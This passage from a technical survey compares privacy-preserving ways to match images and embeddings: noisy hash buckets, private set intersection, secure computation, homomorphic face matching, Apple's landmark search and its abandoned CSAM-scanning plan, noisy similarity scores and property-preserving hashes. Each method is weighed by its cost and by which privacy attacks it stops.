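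These averages probably include many copies that are almost identical to the original. Heavier edits are riskier. For a cut-off of two mismatches, the chance that the bucket contains the original is roughly:

| The client's version of the picture | Bits that differ | Chance that the original is in the bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Same hash | 0 | 99% |
| Enlarged by half | 6 | 98% |
| Small thumbnail | 18 | 93% |
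| Lower recommended threshold | 32 | 83% |
| Upper recommended threshold | 70 | 47% |

A service that chose T = 70 to catch heavy edits would therefore lose about half of the copies near that limit before the real comparison began.

The simplest second stage is to send the client every hash in the bucket. For a database of 2²³ (about 8.4 million) images, a complete check took 0.40 seconds and used 6.7 MiB of traffic. The client and server were in the same data-centre region, connected by a 1 Gbit/s link.

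However, that traffic seems too low. Without buckets, each hash took up about 74 bytes, so 6.7 MiB is about 95,000 hashes, or 1.1% of the database instead of 9.3%. The timing tests used different images than the Twitter simulation did, but nine bits should still put about 9% of unrelated images in the bucket. At 9.3%, the client would receive about 780,000 hashes, or 55 MiB. Judging by the times without buckets, the check would take a little over two seconds on the same link. On a phone with a 20-megabit connection, the download alone would take 23 seconds.

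### Why does sending the bucket expose the list?

A client that receives a bucket can read every hash in it, including those unrelated to its picture. The client can also send random bits instead of the hash of a real picture. Each entry in the list then has about a 9% chance of appearing in each reply, so after 50 such queries the client would hold about 99% of the list.

Sharing the hashes may be acceptable for a list of known disinformation. Someone who wants to spread a listed picture could edit it until it no longer matched, but Hua and colleagues suggest that user reports could keep the list up to date. For abuse images or private intimate pictures, sharing the hashes would give strangers the starting point for inversion attacks and let abusers check whether a victim had reported a picture.

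A secure sketch, the building block of the fuzzy extractors that protect stored faces, exposes less. For each hash in the bucket, the server sends error-correcting data and a scrambled version of the hash. A client whose hash is close enough to the stored one can use the data to recover the stored one, and the server then helps the client check the result without seeing that result. A client with nothing similar should learn very little, provided the stored hashes are hard to guess. Hua and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold for real images.

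### Three kinds of cryptographic matching

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In a classic version, the client has a secret number a and the server has a secret number b. Each party turns its items into elements of a mathematical group and raises them to its own secret power, and the other party then raises the results to its power. Because

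$$(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a$$

equal items end up with equal values, while neither party can work backwards to the other's items. But this finds only identical hashes. A takedown service that used it with PDQ, for example, would miss most heavily compressed copies.

Private information retrieval lets a client fetch one record without revealing which. The client sends an encrypted 1 for the record it wants and an encrypted 0 for each of the others. The server multiplies each record D_i by its encrypted number b_i and adds up the products:

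$$\sum_i b_i D_i = D_{\text{wanted}}$$

The server computes on encrypted numbers, so it can't identify the record it returns. In this basic form, it has to process every record, because skipping one would require the client to reveal that it didn't need that record. The client must also know the position of the record it needs, which someone looking for a similar picture normally doesn't.

Two-party computation is more general, since it can evaluate any function of two private inputs, including whether one party's list contains a hash within T of the other party's hash. One method, the garbled circuit, breaks the function into logic gates. One party encrypts the table of possible results for each gate, and the other works through the gates without learning what the intermediate values mean. Another method splits every number into two random-looking shares, one for each party, and calculates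 on the shares. Both methods compute Hamming distance exactly, so they add no missed matches, but the parties must exchange a lot of data. In the tests by Hua and colleagues, a garbled circuit used about 190 kilobytes of traffic to compare one pair of 32-byte hashes.

### How long does a cryptographic match take?

*Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) combines private retrieval with private comparison. The server sorts its hashes into buckets in advance. The client computes a bucket number from its own PDQ hash and retrieves that bucket without revealing to the server which one it chose. The two parties then privately compare the client's hash with the hashes in that bucket.

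According to Hua and colleagues, one query against about a million hashes took 27.5 seconds, after a one-time setup of 37.2 seconds. Both programs ran on the same workstation, so these times include no network delay. Even among edited copies whose hashes stayed within about 25 bits of the original's, the protocol missed 16.8%. An edit can change the bucket number, and the client then searches the wrong bucket.

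Kulshrestha and Mayer describe their constructions as practical for mobile devices, while Hua and colleagues call the overhead prohibitive. Whether the constructions are practical depends on the use. A phone could check a few photographs overnight, but checking 50 incoming pictures a day would take 23 minutes of computation, and a warning that arrives half a minute after the picture may come too late.

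Noisy buckets shrink the list before the resource-intensive stage. The table gives the largest database for which Hua and colleagues could complete the test both ways. CrypTen, which uses shares, and EMP, which uses garbled circuits, are software packages for two-party computation.

| Second stage | Database | Without buckets | With buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the hashes | 4.2 million | 12.4 s, 295 MiB | 0.43 s, 3.3 MiB |
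| Secure sketch | 524,000 | 5,702 s, 159 MiB | 6.0 s, 1.9 MiB |
| CrypTen | 65,536 | 147 s, 7,534 MiB | 2.2 s, 84 MiB |
| EMP | 65,536 | 118 s, 12,158 MiB | 1.2 s, 133 MiB |

The CrypTen times are lower bounds because the test ran a helper that is supposed to be independent on the client's own machine. For a million hashes, EMP with buckets took 20.2 seconds, slightly less than Kulshrestha and Mayer's protocol, but it used 2.3 gigabytes of traffic for one picture.

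These tests also seem to have used buckets of about 1.1%. With buckets of 9.3%, EMP would compare about 97,500 hashes per query in a database of a million. At the rate measured without buckets, this would take nearly three minutes and 18 gigabytes, and the test might not have finished, since EMP failed on a database of 131,000 hashes without buckets. Buckets still speed up the cryptography, probably about tenfold, but a garbled circuit would need far too many resources to check every picture on a phone.

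The combined system also leaks information through its buckets. Two-party computation hides the client's hash in the second stage, but the server has already received nine noisy bits. Hua and colleagues speculate that any practical system for a large database has to leak some information, but they leave the proof as an open question.

### Matching faces and other long vectors

Matching learned embeddings privately requires a fuzzy version of private set intersection that finds close vectors as well as identical ones. Many earlier protocols slow down exponentially as vectors get longer. Some include a factor of 2ᵈ for vectors of d numbers, which is about 10¹⁵⁴ for a 512-number face vector.

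Son, Paik and colleagues, in *Doubly Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection for High-dimensional Data with Cosine Similarity*, avoid this factor with homomorphic encryption:

1. The client encrypts its vectors and sends them to the server.
2. The server calculates the cosine similarity of each client vector with each of its own, without decrypting anything.
3. It subtracts the threshold and applies a polynomial that approximates the sign function, so that scores above the threshold become roughly 1 and scores below it roughly −1.
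4. It adds random noise to cover traces of its own data in the small errors this leaves.
5. The client decrypts the result and learns which of its vectors have a match. The server learns nothing about them.

The method is manageable because one encrypted message holds many numbers. If the client has N vectors, the server has M, and n is the encryption's size parameter, the server evaluates the sign polynomial about 2NM/n times. With n = 65,536, comparing one face with a million takes 31 evaluations instead of a million. Son and colleagues report that matching 512-number vectors takes a few minutes. The polynomial is unreliable very close to the threshold, so the result may be wrong for borderline faces.

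The protocol also assumes that no vector could match two of the server's entries. If two entries are at right angles, this requires a cosine threshold above about 0.71. Different people's face vectors are often nearly at right angles, but DiffMI's tests used a threshold of only 0.23 for ArcFace, so an ordinary face gallery would not meet the assumption.

Text search has the same problem, because language models now often look up documents by comparing vectors. According to *CoSecRAG* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026), existing methods that hide both the query and the database by splitting them into shares still use a lot of resources. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026) aims to make private search with such vectors practical at scale.

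### A private image search in daily use

Apple's Enhanced Visual Search, which lets iPhone users search their photographs for landmarks, shows that private search with learned embeddings can work at scale. Apple described it in October 2024 in *Combining Machine Learning and Homomorphic Encryption in the Apple Ecosystem*. The phone finds a part of the photograph that may show a landmark, computes an embedding of that part and encrypts it. The server compares the encrypted embedding with those of known landmarks and returns an encrypted answer that only the phone can read.

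To save time, Apple divides its landmarks into groups of similar embeddings, and the phone works out which group to search. The choice of group is a coarse embedding, since it narrows down what the photograph might show. Apple therefore routes queries through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address, and has phones send fake queries among the real ones. The queries that reach the server may reveal that someone has a picture resembling the landmarks in one group, but not who that person is.

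This works well for landmarks because Apple doesn't need to know who is asking, its list isn't secret, and a missed match does little harm. A service looking for abuse images can't assume that any of these conditions holds.

### Apple's plan for abuse images

Apple's 2021 plan for iCloud photographs used private set intersection, but it sent the result to Apple instead of the user. Its hash function, NeuralHash, was meant to give edited copies of a picture the same hash, so that exact matching would be enough. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) explains that the protocol revealed matching pictures only if an account had more than a set number of them. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports that Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30 pictures,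 and that a person would review accounts that exceeded it.

Secret sharing makes such a threshold possible. The phone hides a key as the value f(0) of a random polynomial of degree 29:

$$f(x) = \text{key} + c_1x + c_2x^2 + \dots + c_{29}x^{29}$$

Each uploaded photograph comes with one point on the polynomial, encrypted so that Apple can read it only if the photograph's hash is on the list. Apple needs 30 of these points to work out the polynomial and therefore the key, and learns nothing about the key from 29.

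The threshold protects people from isolated false matches. Suppose an innocent photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the list. About one in ten people with 100,000 photographs would then have at least one false match, but practically nobody would have 30 if the matches were independent. The matches might not be independent if, for example, someone takes a burst of nearly identical photographs.

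The number of matches can reveal information even when it is below the threshold. The IETF slides *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications* list what the server learns in each variant of the protocol. In the basic threshold version, the server always learns how many pictures matched. A "fuzzy" version obscures that number while it is below the threshold.

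Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared that governments could use the system for mass surveillance. Apple postponed the plan within weeks and later scrapped it, according to *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*. In an August 2023 letter to Heat Initiative, a child safety group, Apple's Erik Neuenschwander wrote that scanning everyone's private iCloud photos would create new openings for data thieves, and that scanning for one kind of content could lead to demands to search for others.

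### Who decides what is on the list?

Neuenschwander's second reason applies however well the cryptography hides a picture. If a system reports matches to the server, its operator can use the protocol itself to carry out the matching attack. To find out who has a political cartoon, the operator can add the cartoon's hash to the list. The protocol then reports each copy with near certainty, whereas nine noisy bits would leave the operator only 40% certain, even for the most popular picture on Twitter. Apple's threshold would make this harder, but an operator could add 30 pictures that circulate within one political group.

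If only the client gets the answer, the operator learns nothing by adding the cartoon. But a warning that only the user sees won't stop someone who wants abuse images, and that person could also edit a picture until the warning disappeared. Hua and colleagues therefore propose their system for use against disinformation and harassment, and say it may not be suitable for abuse images.

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, offer a partial answer for systems that report to the server. They describe three things the public could verify even though the list stays secret:

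- Outside groups, such as child protection organisations, have approved the list.
- A particular lawful picture is not on the list.
- Users whose pictures match by mistake will eventually hear about it.

The first check moves trust from the company to the outside groups, which helps if they work in different countries and no single government controls them all. The second could catch the addition of a well-known cartoon, but only if someone thinks to ask about it. It would do little for a leaked document, because a whistleblower who asked about it would reveal that they had it. The third comes too late to prevent the match. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't settle whether people should trust the list or the software.

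### Adding noise to the scores

The operator may also need protection from its clients. A few hundred exact similarity scores can reveal a stored face embedding, so Razeghi and Rahimi (2026), in *ScoreShield*, add noise to the scores before the service releases them. If q is the client's vector and the rows of E are the stored ones, the service returns

$$\hat{s} = \text{clip}(Eq + w), \qquad w_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \frac{2\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

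where clip moves any score outside the range from −1 to 1 to the nearest end. The aim is differential privacy for each stored record. Replacing one record should change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ.

A strong guarantee requires so much noise that the scores become useless. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the noise has a standard deviation of 8.9, while the scores range only from −1 to 1. Razeghi and Rahimi therefore test face recognition at much higher values of ε. In the table, LFW accuracy is again the share of photograph pairs sorted correctly, where guessing gives 50%. The last column is the share of genuine matches accepted on IJB-B, a harder collection, when the system may accept only one stranger in a million.

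| ε, with δ = 10⁻⁴ | LFW accuracy | Genuine matches accepted, IJB-B |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 99.7% | 89.5% |
| 100 | 92.1% | 73.2% |
| 70 | 86.7% | 53.8% |
| 35 | 71.5% | Target not reachable |
| 20 | 61.7% | Target not reachable |

An ε of 100 allows a factor of about 10⁴³, which guarantees practically nothing, yet the noise it requires still makes about one decision in 13 wrong on an easy benchmark. The formula also gives too little noise at such values. For ε = 100 it gives a standard deviation of 0.089, while the exact condition for Gaussian noise requires about 0.18. Results that rely on the formula therefore have an even weaker guarantee than their stated ε implies.

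Noise with a weak formal guarantee can still hinder a particular attack, and even moderate noise would spoil a reconstruction that relies on exact scores. But the guarantee covers only one release. An attacker who gets 100 scores for the same pair of vectors, each with fresh noise, can average them and reduce the noise tenfold. Razeghi and Rahimi leave repeated queries to future work.

They also tested the method on text search, where a language model answers questions using retrieved Wikipedia passages. One model answered 60.9% of questions correctly with exact scores, but only 39.7% with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The second result was slightly worse than the model's accuracy with no passages.

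The same method can protect a table of all pairwise similarities in a collection, which a company might release so that others can find duplicates or clusters. Adding independent noise to each entry usually produces a table that no set of vectors could have. Replacing it with the nearest valid table makes the worst-case total squared error grow as n² instead of n³ for n records, without weakening the privacy guarantee.

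None of this protects the client, whose vector q reaches the service without any noise.

### Hashes that preserve only a yes or no

A property-preserving hash is built to answer one question about two inputs, such as whether they lie within a distance t of each other. Anyone with the hashes of x and y can run a public procedure that gives the right answer P(x,y) almost every time:

$$\text{eval}\big(h(x),h(y)\big) = P(x,y)$$

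Ordinary perceptual hashes make no such promise, which is why small, deliberate changes to a picture can defeat them.

The promise requires long hashes. The main building block in *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* has a length proportional to tλ, where λ sets the level of security. With t = 32 and the common choice λ = 128, this is about 4,000 bits before any constant factor, 16 times the length of a PDQ hash. Much of the research therefore tries to make these schemes more efficient. *Privacy-Preserving Hamming Distance Computation with Property-Preserving Hashing* (2025), for example, focuses on the Hamming distance calculation.

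Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, compare pixels directly instead of using a perceptual hash. Two images match if the total increase in pixel brightness and the total decrease are each below t/2. An attacker therefore has to change an image substantially to avoid a match. But cropping or shifting an image also changes nearly every pixel, so these harmless edits would cause missed matches.

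The hash is t log₂ n bits long for a picture with n pixel values. For a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the hash is shorter than the picture only if t is below about 650, which allows an average change of less than one brightness level out of 255 per pixel. Comparing two such pictures took 0.078 seconds with changes of up to 1%, so checking one picture against a million others would take about 22 hours on one processor. Asghar and colleagues divide colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 blocks each. At 0.0128 seconds per block, a comparison takes about 13 seconds, or 264 seconds if the hash has to tolerate changes of 14%. Many processors could share the work.

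A property-preserving hash does not prevent the matching attack. A server that receives h(x) can hash its own target picture and run the public procedure, and it can link two clients in the same way. Asghar and colleagues give some evidence that recovering a picture from its hash takes a lot of computation, but they define the problem for pictures with random pixels, and real photographs are much easier to guess. A server that already had a near-duplicate could also change it one pixel value at a time to get closer to the client's picture, much as with a PDQ hash.

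### Which attacks does each protection stop?

None of these methods prevents membership inference against an encoder's training data, because that attack uses the attacker's own pictures. The table covers the other attacks, for the case where everyone follows the protocol.

| Protection | Server matches the client's picture with a chosen one | Server links two clients | Server works out what the picture shows | Client obtains the stored list or vectors |
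|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy bits, server sends the bucket | Harder with one message, easy with several | Much harder | Untested, but likely harder with one message | Easy within about 50 queries |
| Noisy bits, then two-party computation | Harder with one message, easy with several | Much harder | Untested, but likely harder with one message | Stopped, though the client can test its own pictures |
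| Cryptographic matching, client gets the answer | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, though the client can test its own pictures |
| Cryptographic matching, server gets the answer | Stopped only for pictures not on the list | Stopped only for pictures not on the list | Stopped only for pictures not on the list | Stopped |
| The same, with Apple's threshold | Also stopped for listed pictures below the threshold | Also stopped for listed pictures below the threshold | Also stopped for listed pictures below the threshold | Stopped |
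| Public verification of the list | Harder to add a target secretly | No direct effect | No direct effect | No effect |
| Noisy scores | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Harder with one release, easier with several |
| Property-preserving hash | Not stopped | Not stopped | Some evidence, for random pixels only | Depends on who holds the hashes |
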